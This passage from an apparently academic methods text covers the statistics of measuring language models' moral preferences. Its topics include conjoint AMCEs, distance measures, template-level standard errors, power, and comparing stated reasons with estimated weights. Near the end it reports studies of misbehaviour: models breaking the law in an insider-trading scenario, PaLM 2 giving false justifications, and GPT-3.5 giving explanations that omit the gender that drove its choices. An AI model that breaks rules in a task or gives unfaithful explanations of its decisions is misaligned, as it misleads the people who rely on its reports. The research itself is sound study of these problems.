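The gap is therefore large only if the feature interacts with others and the two mixes differ. For the tie-breaking judge, age has an effect of 0.50 when the groups are equal in size and none when they are unequal. If the groups are equal in 60% of the target population's dilemmas but only 20% of the study's, the gap is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, and the AMCE is 0.30 in the population, compared with 0.10 in the study.

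De la Cuesta and colleagues applied this to an experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 people each chose between ten pairs of political candidates described by 13 features. In the original analysis, being a woman lowered a presidential candidate's chance of being chosen by 2.42 percentage points and a congressional candidate's by only 0.09. But the uniform draw had given two thirds of the Republican candidates a neutral or pro-choice position on abortion, a position that only three of 296 actual Republican legislators held.

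When the researchers averaged over profiles that matched the members of the 115th Congress, women running for Congress were at a disadvantage as Republicans and at an advantage as Democrats. The result for presidential candidates hardly changed, because gender interacted little with their other features. The target population included only election winners, because the researchers could not find data on all candidates for most of the features.

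A researcher can build the target mix into the design by drawing whole profiles from it. If only the frequency of each separate feature is known, the researcher can draw each feature independently at that frequency, but the estimate is then right only if no three features interact. The researcher can instead keep the uniform draw, fit a model with all the two-way interactions, and reweight its estimates to match the target mix. This is less precise, but it lets the researcher calculate the AMCE for several target mixes from one set of answers.

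For many moral dilemmas, no target population exists. For example, nobody has a record of all the crashes in which a car had to hit either a child or two pensioners. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest comparing several hypothetical mixes in such cases. They reanalysed an experiment in which Peterson gave respondents a candidate's party and between one and nine other facts. Respondents favoured their own party less when they knew more. The reanalysis compared a mix in which each fact appears 20% of the time with one in which each appears 80% of the time, and found that most of the decline came from two facts, the candidates' positions on abortion and on deficit spending.

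A study of moral verdicts could do the same with group sizes and report the weight of age when groups are equal, slightly unequal and very unequal. Hainmueller and colleagues recommend the uniform mix unless there is a strong reason to use another, and it has the advantage of producing enough rare combinations to study. But de la Cuesta and colleagues point out that researchers run conjoint experiments mainly because features affect judgments jointly, which is also when the choice of mix matters most.

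### What an average says about majorities

A level can have a positive AMCE even when most people don't prefer it, as the political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik showed. The following example has the same structure as one that their critics use to explain this.

Groups are young or old, contain one or two people, and cross the road legally or illegally, with every level equally likely. Of the judges, 30% always save the younger group. The other 70% save the larger group. If the groups are the same size, they save the one crossing legally, and if legality is also equal, they save the older one. So when two groups differ only in age, 70% of judges save the older group.

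The AMCE of youth is 0.50 among the 30%. It is weaker among the 70%, at −0.125, because size and legality are both equal in only a quarter of the dilemmas. Across all judges it is 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.7 × 0.125 ≈ 0.06, so the study reports a preference for the young.

The AMCE reflects both which level of a feature each judge prefers and how often that preference overrides the other features, so a minority that always decides by age can outweigh a majority that uses age only to break ties. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik proved that when all features vary uniformly and independently, the AMCE is proportional to a difference in Borda scores. The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it, and it can elect an option that a majority would reject in a direct contest. They concluded that the AMCE reveals little about the questions political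 scientists usually ask.

Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion. They argue that the AMCE measures how much a feature changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever the structure of voters' preferences. Of 82 articles on voting that they reviewed, 87% used vote shares, or the individual votes behind them, as a main outcome. They add that every average effect combines the direction of individual effects with their size. For instance, a drug can lengthen life on average even if it slightly shortens the lives of most patients.

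Their main example is whether a candidate is right-handed. Nearly all voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if two candidates were otherwise identical. A count of preferences would then make handedness look more important than any policy. But handedness would change almost no votes in real elections, where candidates differ in many other ways, so its AMCE would be close to zero.

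They also argue that researchers can rarely answer the question about majorities directly from conjoint data. With eight two-level features, there are 16,383 contests between a woman and a man, so 1,000 respondents making 20 choices each would give little more than one answer per contest. Estimating who would win a majority therefore requires a statistical model. Estimating the share of voters who prefer a level is even harder, because each person answers so few questions. Acharya and colleagues' estimate of how many respondents preferred a female candidate depends on such a model.

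Which measure to use depends on how the verdicts will be used. If a randomly chosen judge decided each crash, the AMCE would correctly predict how much more often young groups would survive in that mix of crashes. If a country were voting on whether cars should favour the young, the number of people on each side would matter, and the AMCE could favour the side with fewer votes. Asking people directly about the rule, as Bigman and Gray did, would be safer.

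The sign of the AMCE can also change with the mix of dilemmas. If the groups in the example always had the same size and legal status, the AMCE of youth would be 0.3 × 0.50 − 0.7 × 0.50 = −0.20, so the same judges would appear to favour the young in one study and the old in the other.

A single language model is easier to study in this respect because it can judge all 16,383 contests many times. A researcher can report both the model's verdicts when groups differ only in age and how often age changes its verdict in a realistic mix of scenarios.

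### Measuring the distance between a model and people

Comparing AMCEs between two judges can mislead if a feature has more than two levels. Suppose people save children in 65% of choices, adults in 50% and elderly people in 35%, while a model saves them in 60%, 60% and 30%. With adults as the reference level, the AMCE of being elderly is −0.15 for people and −0.30 for the model, so the model seems twice as harsh. With children as the reference level, it is −0.30 for both. Marginal means don't depend on the reference level, and those for elderly people differ by only 5 percentage points. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore compare groups of respondents by their marginal means, following the advice of Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley.

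Most Moral Machine features have only two levels, so the reference level is not the main problem there. The difficulty comes from combining nine features into one number. Ahmad and Takemoto and Takemoto use the Euclidean distance between the model's weights m and the human weights h:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

This formula treats a gap of 0.3 on gender as equal to a gap of 0.3 on humans versus pets. A carmaker or regulator might consider one of them much more serious. Squaring also makes the largest gaps count most, even on features that people hardly care about. For GPT-4, Ahmad and Takemoto give both weights for six features:

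| Feature | GPT-4 | People | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | above 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| More lives | above 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Obeying the law | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Women over men | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Fit over less fit | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.09 |

The published weights are rounded, so the squared gaps are approximate. The largest is for pedestrians versus passengers, one of the two weakest human preferences. Fitness is the only feature on which GPT-4's preference is opposite to people's, and it contributes about 15% of the total. The rest comes from features on which GPT-4 has the same preference as people, but more strongly.

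The distance formula does not distinguish between these two kinds of disagreement. People's weight on age is 0.5, so a model that always spares the young and a model that ignores age are both 0.5 away from them. The same problem affects the total. On the six character features, Ahmad and Takemoto's human weights are 0.6 for species, 0.6 for number, 0.5 for age, 0.3 for status, 0.2 for fitness and 0.1 for gender. Three imaginary judges would have these distances from people:

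| Judge | Weight on each of the six features | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin every time | 0 | 1.05 |
| Always spares the side that people favour | 1 | 1.58 |
| Always spares the other side | −1 | 3.42 |

By this measure, a judge that ignores the dilemmas is closer to people than one that always agrees with the majority. Larger models could therefore have smaller distances because their views are more human-like, or because they hold the same views less rigidly. Takemoto notes that the slow rate of improvement depends on how one interprets the distance. Reporting the number of features on which a model leans the same way as people, and separately the average strength of its preferences, would help to show which had changed. Readers could also compare a model's distance with those of the three imaginary judges.

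Ng and Kasneci do not measure distances, because their human scores are not choice rates and cannot be subtracted from a model's. They test only whether the model puts the countries in the same order as the human data. A model can have stronger preferences than people without scoring worse, so this comparison cannot show whether its preferences are too strong everywhere.

How closely models match people also depends on the questions asked. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline in how heavily they relied on different moral concerns, such as loyalty, the opposite of Takemoto's result. The evidence is weak because the study used few questions and responses and only one human sample, but it is a reason not to treat a trend in Moral Machine distances as a trend in moral judgment generally.

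### One judge against a crowd

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the conclusion that models have exaggerated, almost deterministic preferences while people's are more graded. But the human figures are averages over millions of people who disagree, and such an average can look graded even if each person is completely rigid, as in the earlier example of a 75-to-25 split over age.

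This could account for much of the gap on species and group size, where GPT-4's weights are close to those of a single consistent judge who holds the majority's view. It accounts less easily for the rest. A weight of 0.4 on gender means that GPT-4 spares women in about 70% of the relevant dilemmas, so it has no fixed rule about gender. Its choices may depend on the other features, the order of the options or chance.

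It also doesn't explain a model that leans the opposite way from people, though such a model may not be unusual compared with individual people. The human weight of 0.2 on fitness means that people spared the less fit side about 40% of the time, so a model that always spares that side could be agreeing with a large minority.

One could estimate from the Moral Machine's records how much of the milder human average comes from disagreement between visitors. Each session included two dilemmas about age. If 75% of visitors always spare the young and the others always spare the old, every visitor gives the same answer to both. If instead each visitor has a 75% chance of sparing the young each time, only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of visitors do. The closer the actual share is to 100%, the more of the milder average comes from disagreement, after allowing for differences in traffic signals and the car's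 path between the two dilemmas.

A model's settings can also affect the estimated weights. Ahmad and Takemoto ran each model with its default settings, which may differ between providers. If a model has a 60% chance of choosing the woman at temperature 1, that chance rises to 98% at temperature 0.1, and the weight on gender rises from 0.20 to 0.97. But Hung and colleagues found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 made little difference to their estimates. This would make sense if the models already gave the same answer almost every time in most scenarios.

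A single judge is also harder to match with a crowd on scenarios that divide the crowd. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments with people's on real-life dilemmas and found that they matched closely when people agreed and much less closely as disagreement grew. A single consistent judge would produce part of this pattern even if it always sided with the majority. Because it always gives the same verdict, it would differ by 5 percentage points from a crowd that splits 95 to 5, and by 40 points from one that splits 60 to 40.

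Combining several models may not reproduce the judgments of a human crowd. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) had models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families choose among six actions, each reflecting a different moral concern, and found markedly similar profiles across families. Models disagree more in the Moral Machine dilemmas, where some Claude versions favour passengers and others pedestrians, but not necessarily in the same proportions as people.

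Even if every person is as rigid as the model, replacing the crowd with one model changes who survives. With the 75-to-25 crowd, old groups would survive a quarter of the crashes between young and old, but they would survive none if the same consistent model were in every car. "Uncompromising" is therefore a fair description of the outcome if a single model made all the decisions.

### Why logistic coefficients are hard to compare

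A logistic choice model does not avoid this problem, because its coefficients, as noted earlier, also depend on the judge's consistency. Each one is a ratio, b = β / σ, where β is how much the judge values the feature and σ is the size of the random part of the judge's choices. The answers reveal only the ratio. In this example, the second model has the larger coefficient for youth but gives up fewer lives for it:

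| | Coefficient per life | Coefficient for youth | Youth in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Model 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Model 2's larger coefficient for youth may reflect more consistent answers rather than greater concern for age, so comparing only the two youth coefficients could be misleading. The exchange rate in the last column avoids this problem because σ cancels out when one coefficient is divided by another.

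Another check is to plot one model's coefficients against the other's. If the points lie on a straight line through the origin, the models have the same preferences and differ only in consistency. A point well off the line marks a feature on which their preferences differ, though it takes several features to see the line clearly.

Leaving a feature out of the regression can shrink the other coefficients even if the design draws every feature at random. Suppose youth adds 1.0 to a group's value, and a feature missing from the regression adds 2 in half of the dilemmas and subtracts 2 in the other half. The young group then wins 95% of the first half and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. A regression without the missing feature gives youth a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 1.0. Two models that give age the same weight can therefore have different coefficients for youth if the missing feature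 affects only one model's verdicts. The AMCE doesn't have this problem, because random drawing makes it correct whichever other features the regression includes.

### Models as stand-ins for human respondents

Some researchers hope to replace human respondents with models, which requires a closer match than a similar ranking of features. The six replications by Hung and colleagues covered 13 set-ups on subjects such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. Each simulated respondent saw the same pairs of profiles as the person it imitated. The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

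| What had to match people's answers | Result |
|---|---|
| How often each separate level appeared in the chosen profiles | Every model passed in every set-up |
| How often each whole combination of levels appeared | Every model failed in three of the six studies |
| The choices of the individual person imitated | No model passed |
| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually passed or came close |
| Size of the AMCEs | Often failed |

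The success in the first row means little, because a coin toss would probably also pass. Suppose young groups make up 75% of the profiles that people choose and 50% of those that a coin-tossing judge chooses. Hung and colleagues measure the difference between the two distributions with the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The distance here is 0.18, below their limit of 0.30.

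The test of individual choices is at the other extreme. People do not always make the same choice twice, so even a very good imitation would get some of their choices wrong.

If models are to replace human respondents, the sizes of the AMCEs matter most. Hung and colleagues required the root mean squared difference between the models' AMCEs and people's to be below 0.05, the median size of an AMCE in 15 well-known forced-choice studies. An error larger than that can be as big as the effect a study is trying to measure. The models' errors often exceeded this limit, and usually fewer than 70% of their estimates fell within the human 95% confidence intervals. The models were even worse at reproducing how effects varied between subgroups.

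The differences between models were often larger than the statistical uncertainty of the estimates, so a researcher who used only one model could reach a conclusion that another model's results would contradict.

Hung and colleagues treat the agreement they found as an upper limit on how well these models can simulate people, because the models may have seen the original studies in training. They recommend simulated respondents for pilot tests and exploration, not as substitutes for a human sample. They chose quick, inexpensive models that fit an ordinary research budget rather than the most advanced ones, so the results don't show what the best models can do.

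## How certain the estimated weights are

A standard error reflects only the variation included in the analysis, so Hung and colleagues' five models could differ by more than their standard errors suggested. A researcher can collect thousands of answers from a language model and still include very little of the variation.

Suppose a researcher writes ten templates, each with one version in which the harm is a means and one in which it is a side effect. A model judges each version 20 times, giving 400 answers. Because these answers all come from the same ten templates, they are not 400 independent pieces of evidence about how the model treats harm as a means.

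### Draws, templates and models

The answers vary for three reasons. A model that samples its words at random can give opposite verdicts on the same story from one draw to the next. The weight also differs between templates. For example, harm as a means might lower approval by 30 points in a story about a hospital and not at all in one about a park. Finally, another model might have different weights on every story. Repeating a prompt reduces only the uncertainty from random draws. To learn how the weight varies between stories or models, the researcher needs more stories or more models.

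NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement by the US standards agency, gives an example that separates variation in answers to the same question from variation between questions. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of benchmark questions. On word problems about small tables, their answers to any one question were fairly consistent, but their scores varied a good deal between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, scores varied less between questions, but answers to the same question were less consistent. Repeating questions therefore reduces uncertainty more for the logic set, while adding new questions reduces it more for the table set.

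### The formula and an example

For a weight measured as the difference between two conditions, the squared standard error is

SE² = σ_T² / T + σ_D² / N

Here T is the number of templates, and σ_T is the standard deviation of the true weight across templates. N is the total number of draws per condition, and σ_D² is the sampling variance of the difference between one draw from each condition. A yes-or-no answer with a yes rate near one half has a variance of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so σ_D² is about 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

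If σ_T is 0.2, two designs that each cost 400 answers compare as follows:

| Design | Template part | Draw part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 templates, 20 draws per condition | 0.04 / 10 = 0.0040 | 0.5 / 200 = 0.0025 | 0.081 |
| 100 templates, 2 draws per condition | 0.04 / 100 = 0.0004 | 0.5 / 200 = 0.0025 | 0.054 |
| Either design, ignoring templates | left out | 0.0025 | 0.050 |

Treating all 400 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.05 for both designs, which is nearly right with a hundred templates but far too small with ten. With ten, the analysis would produce a "significant" effect of harm as a means 22% of the time instead of 5%, even if the average effect were zero. Collecting 2,000 draws per version from the same ten templates would raise that rate to 88%, because the reported standard error would shrink to 0.005 while the real one stayed above 0.063.

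In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern in simulations of studies that use models to score texts. Confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt and scoring model missed the true value more often as the number of items grew. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

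A researcher can get the corrected figure without special software by calculating the weight separately in each template, taking the standard deviation of the ten weights and dividing it by √10. Draw noise adds to the spread of these weights, so their standard deviation should be about √(0.04 + 0.5/20) = 0.255, and dividing by √10 gives 0.081 again. With only ten templates, a 95% interval should extend 2.26 standard errors each way rather than the usual 1.96, or about ±0.18.

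This calculation relies on every template appearing in both versions. If a story makes the model more lenient in general, it raises both approval rates, and its effect cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends paired comparisons for this reason. If the two conditions used different stories, ten in each, and approval rates varied between stories with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be about 0.14.

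The largest source of variation in the raw answers may not add the most uncertainty to the average. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation bias the judgments of 12 models, attributes 2.6% of the variance to differences between models, 6.6% to differences between items and the remaining 91% to variation within those groups. In a study with ten items and 100 answers to each, the item share would contribute 6.6 / 10 = 0.66 to the variance of the average. The 91%, if it were all draw noise, would contribute 91 / 1,000 = 0.09, so the items would add about seven times as much variance as the draws.

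### Clark's fallacy and mixed-effects models

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the same mistake in studies of language, which he called the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose 50 people read ten nouns and ten verbs aloud, and they read the nouns faster. A test that treats only the people as a sample shows that other people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs. It doesn't show that people generally read nouns faster than verbs, because ten other nouns might be harder. Statisticians call the words a *fixed* effect if the analysis treats them as the complete set of interest, and a *random* effect if it treats them as a sample from a larger set.

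According to R-bloggers' *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Coleman raised the problem in 1964, and many psycholinguists kept analysing their data incorrectly even after Clark made it well known. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated the standard tests, which treated either the people or the words as a sample but not both. In extreme cases these tests produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Judd, Westfall and Kenny's *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) extended the warning to other fields. Studies of implicit attitudes, for instance, show participants photographs of Black and White people but seldom treat the photographs as a sample.

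The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which includes both fixed and random effects. For template t, it might be

approve = β₀ + u_t + (β₁ + w_t) · means + error

β₁ is the average weight of harm as a means. The term u_t allows some stories to get more approval than others, and w_t allows the weight itself to differ between stories. The software estimates how much u and w vary, and the variance of w is the σ_T² of the earlier formula. Baayen, in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, recommends such models over separate tests by person and by word, and logistic versions for yes-or-no data.

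A model with u_t but not w_t still gives too small a standard error, because it assumes that the weight is the same in every story. The sample code in the validity-guided workflow includes only terms like u_t, but the accompanying advice is to consider terms like w_t when the condition varies within items, as it does here.

Differences between language models can cause the same problem. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used a regression that gave each model its own overall leniency but assumed that a story's language affected all models equally. The estimated effect of a Chinese story was close to zero because some models judged Chinese stories more leniently and others more harshly. *DEPART* (2026), which compares seven models across 54 languages, avoids this for one of its features by estimating a separate coefficient for each model.

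Messing treats models as fixed, because researchers usually choose them deliberately and don't want to generalise to all models. This suits most studies of moral verdicts. Reporting each model's weights is more informative than reporting an average with a standard error, because a dozen models from five companies are not a random sample.

### What one template can show

With a single template, the standard error of the general weight in the example is at least 0.2, however many times the model answers. The researcher could not estimate this error from the data, because one story gives no information about how the weight varies between stories. The result applies only to that text, model and settings.

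A hospital that always uses the same form to ask a model about priorities needs to know only how the model responds to that form. NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider range. A researcher who concludes that a model "cares about" the difference between means and side effects is making a claim about the wider range.

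Libert and colleagues scored the coherence of each model's decisions from 0 to 1 and found large differences between scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 in the chemical-leak scenario but 0.21 in one about a financial service's data policy. Rewording an insider-trading scenario changed the rate at which a model broke the law by up to 88.7 percentage points. For several models, the standard deviation between paraphrases was about ten times the standard error calculated from 100 responses to one wording.

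In Messing's general formula, the variance from each source is divided by the number of levels sampled from that source, so writing ten paraphrases of one story does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a single plot. Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists often overlook this, treating people as a sample but not stimuli, tasks or research sites, and so make verbal claims that their statistics do not support.

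### Screening many features

Hainmueller and colleagues' immigration experiment described immigrants by nine features with 50 levels in total. Each feature needs one reference level, which leaves 41 comparisons. If none of the levels had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or 88%.

Conjoint studies can use three corrections for multiple testing. Suppose a study tests ten features and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the other five above 0.2. Without correction, five features are significant at the 0.05 level.

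- **Bonferroni** divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Only the two features below 0.005 pass. This limits the chance of making even one false finding, but it misses many real effects.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** sorts the p-values and compares the i-th smallest with 0.05 × i / 10. The largest one to pass is the fourth, 0.019 against a threshold of 0.020, so the four smallest all count as findings. This limits the expected share of false findings among those reported.
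- **Adaptive shrinkage** assumes that some effects are exactly zero and estimates from the data how common these are. It pulls small, uncertain estimates toward zero and leaves large ones nearly unchanged.

In the immigration data, Iraq is the only country of origin that still differs significantly from India after the Bonferroni correction, while the other two methods also largely preserve the penalties for Sudan and Somalia. Bonferroni suits a study that tests a few predictions made in advance, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits an exploratory search. None of the corrections helps if the standard errors don't account for templates, because the p-values are then too small before any correction.

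When testing a language model, a researcher can also screen features on one set of templates and retest the promising ones on new templates. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly recommends replicating studies of people with new stimuli, and often with more stimuli.

*Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (Ham, Imai and Janson, 2024) proposes a different hypothesis test for cases where features interact, partly because choosing the right regression model is hard when there are many features.

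Researchers can also produce false findings by checking the results as answers arrive and stopping once an effect becomes significant. Molitor and colleagues solve this with confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid at every sample size. In their tests, studies often had a better than even chance of stopping early, and the average reduction in sample size often exceeded 25%. The guarantee assumes independent units, so a researcher who studies one model should treat each template, not each answer, as one unit.

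### Power for small weights and interactions

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. If the true weight is 0.10 and σ_T is 0.2, a study with ten templates has only about 29% power, even with unlimited draws. Studies with human participants have the same limit. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when every participant responds to the same stimuli, adding participants typically raises power only up to a maximum that depends on the stimuli.

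For 80% power, the standard error must be no more than about the weight divided by 2.8. For a weight of 0.05, that is 0.018, which requires roughly these numbers:

| Draws per template and condition | Templates | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| 2 | 910 | 3,640 |
| 20 | 205 | 8,200 |
| Unlimited | 130 | Unlimited |

A single draw per condition is best if answers are the only cost, but people also have to write and check the templates. If one template costs as much as c answers, the cheapest number of draws per condition in this example is about 2.5 × √c, or 25 draws when c is 100. With a single draw, the researcher also can't separate template variation from draw noise. The standard error is still correct, but the researcher can't tell whether more templates or more draws would reduce it faster.

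Detecting an interaction of 0.05 takes about 1,700 templates with two draws for each of the four versions, or 13,600 answers in total. This assumes that the interaction varies between templates as much as the weight does.

Messing gives an example of how little repetition can add. In a safety benchmark with 141 items, using three prompts and three scoring models instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three scoring models and eight repetitions cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

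Power calculations based on models' answers can also overstate a study's power. The validity-guided workflow warns that models' answers often vary less than people's, which inflates effect sizes measured in standard deviations. A gap of 0.5 points on a seven-point scale is half a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 1 point, but 2.5 standard deviations if it is 0.2 points. Reporting the gap in points avoids this inflation.

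### The precision of 50,000 scenarios

Takemoto's 50,000 scenarios include about 8,300 dilemmas for each character feature, so the standard error of a weight near zero is about 0.01. The scenarios vary the characters thoroughly, but they all use the same introduction, the same way of describing a crash and the same pair of labels. The standard error therefore measures how well the study predicts the model's answers to more scenarios from the same program. Oh and Demberg found that changing the format moved the weights by much more than this standard error.

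If the weight varied between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error for wordings in general would be about 0.10, ten times the apparent one. Spreading the same 50,000 scenarios over 100 wordings would reduce it to about 0.015.

### When the model always gives the same answer

If a model gives the same verdict every time it sees a prompt, asking again adds no information. Suppose such a model judges 100 templates, each in two versions. Between versions, its verdict changes from disapproval to approval in 15 templates, from approval to disapproval in 5, and stays the same in 80. The estimated weight is 0.10, with a standard error of about 0.044. If the researcher asks every question 20 times and treats the answers as independent, the reported standard error wrongly falls to about 0.016.

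Setting the temperature to zero makes most models behave roughly this way, but they can behave differently at other temperatures. Libert and colleagues ran an insider-trading scenario 300 times at each of several temperatures. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature. Repetition confirmed that these three models respond consistently to that text, but finding out how far their refusal extends would require testing other texts.

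### What a study should report

Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, propose that researchers who use models to label texts plan and document how many prompts, repeated samples and models they use. One reason to do so is that these choices give a researcher a lot of freedom. Messing cites work by Baumann and colleagues in which selective choices of model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of statistically significant effects. A study of moral weights should report:

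- the number of templates, wordings per template, draws per prompt and models, with the model versions and temperature;
- how the researcher chose the templates, and how many they discarded;
- whether the standard errors treat templates as a sample, and whether the conclusions concern these stories or stories like them;
- how much each weight varies between templates, and the weights of each model separately;
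- every feature, level and interaction tested, including those left out of the main results, and the correction for multiple tests;
- the rule for stopping data collection, and whether the researcher looked at the results before stopping.

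## Comparing the weights with the reasons a model gives

When Denise's judge gives the reason "I chose this because it saves more people," the explanation implies that the number of lives has a large weight. A researcher who has estimated the weights can check whether it does. Psychologists made this comparison with people before anyone tried it with language models.

### Which principles people could state

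Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, tested three principles: that a harmful act is worse than a harmful omission, that harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and that harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it. They wrote 18 pairs of stories, six for each principle. In one contact pair, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge in front of a runaway boxcar, and Frank pushes the man off. The 332 participants rated each story from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory). The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was significant in 17.

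The participants then explained up to five of their own contrasting verdicts. They saw the two stories side by side, with a reminder of which one they had judged more permissible. The researchers counted a justification as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the stories that could account for the verdicts. The second column below shows the average of the published differences for the six pairs.

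| Principle | Average difference in rating | Sufficient justification | Unsure how to justify the verdicts | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act worse than omission | 0.89 | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Means worse than side effect | 0.46 | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Contact worse than no contact | 0.47 | 60% | 4% | 13% |

Physical contact and the use of harm as a means moved the ratings by almost the same amount, but people could explain the effect of contact nearly twice as often. Some people identified contact as the difference between the scenarios, then rejected it as a reason. One wrote that they had been "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive".

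The score for an explanation can be wrong if the experiment behind the weight confounded two features. The Evan and Frank scenarios differ in personal force as well as contact, and the later experiment with the pole suggests that force was what mattered. A participant who answered "because he touched him" therefore got credit for a sufficient justification but may have named the wrong feature.

Hauser and colleagues collected justifications from people who approved of Denise's act but not Frank's. Of the 597 answers, they excluded 267 that were blank or added assumptions, such as that the five people would hear the train coming. They judged 70% of the rest insufficient, even though they accepted any true difference between the stories as a justification. For Ned and Oscar, whose stories differ only in the causal role of the harm, 20 of the 23 usable justifications were insufficient.

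Discarding the added assumptions could bias these figures, because some people may have judged the story with the assumption in mind. Cushman and colleagues found evidence that many people invent such assumptions afterwards. People added facts or said they had pressed the wrong button after 9% of the pairs testing contact and means versus side effect, but after only 5% of the pairs testing acts versus omissions. If these answers came from real misreadings and slips, they should have been about equally common for all three principles.

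### The comparison step by step

With a language model, the comparison has four steps, each of which rests on an assumption:

1. **Estimate each feature's weight from the model's choices.** This assumes that the weights reflect the content of the dilemmas, so the researcher must first remove the effects of option order, labels and wording.
2. **Ask for explanations and count how often the model cites each feature.** This assumes that asking for a reason does not change the verdict, which Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results call into question. It also assumes that whoever sorts the explanations recognises a feature under another description, such as age in "she has her whole life ahead of her".
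3. **Put both sets of numbers on one scale.** A weight is a change in probability and can be negative, while a citation rate runs from 0% to 100%. Researchers usually drop the sign of the weight, then subtract the mean from each set and divide by its standard deviation. This assumes that an honest judge cites features in proportion to their weights. A judge that mentions everything that had any influence would break this assumption without saying anything false.
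4. **Correlate the two.** This assumes that one number can summarise the agreement.

Suppose a model's choices and explanations give these figures:

| Feature | Size of weight | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | 0.50 | 90% |
| Gender | 0.40 | 0% |
| Age | 0.30 | 40% |
| Legal crossing | 0.10 | 30% |

The correlation between the weights and the model's stated reasons is 0.42. Without gender it would be 0.93, so almost all of the disagreement comes from that one feature, which the model never mentions. The 0.42 alone doesn't show that the explanations are good on the other three features.

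Toker and colleagues compare rankings, so they don't need a common scale. Their measure, order-faithfulness, is based on how often an explanation puts two changes in the same order as their true effects. In the example, the weights and the citation rates agree on the order of four of the six pairs of features, but disagree on gender versus age and gender versus legal crossing.

### PaLM 2 and "fewer people"

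Sometimes a model's reason is false on the facts of the dilemma. PaLM 2 leaned slightly toward saving less fit characters and smaller groups, so Takemoto asked it why. He selected dilemmas in which both groups were pedestrians, the traffic signal played no role and the car did not swerve. When PaLM 2 saved the less fit group, it often answered that this would "result in the death of fewer people", although the two groups were the same size. It often gave the same reason when it had saved the smaller group and let more people die. Takemoto did not count the answers, so the study gives no rate.

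These answers misdescribe the dilemma, but they don't show how the model reached its verdict. PaLM 2 may have miscounted and then applied the rule it cited, or it may have chosen for another reason, such as the position of the option, and then given the most common justification for that kind of choice. Varying the group sizes in the same dilemmas would separate these possibilities, because a model that follows the rule but counts badly should still save the larger group more often when the difference is large.

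### Measuring effects and explanations together

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, made the full comparison, though with social stereotype and medical exam questions instead of moral dilemmas. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 judged which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

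For each question, GPT-4o listed the features in the text and rewrote the question with one feature removed or, in the stereotype questions, swapped between the two people. The model under test answered every version 50 times. Matton and colleagues define a feature's effect as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the edit, averaged over the edits:

effect = average of Σ P_after(y) × ln [P_after(y) / P_before(y)]

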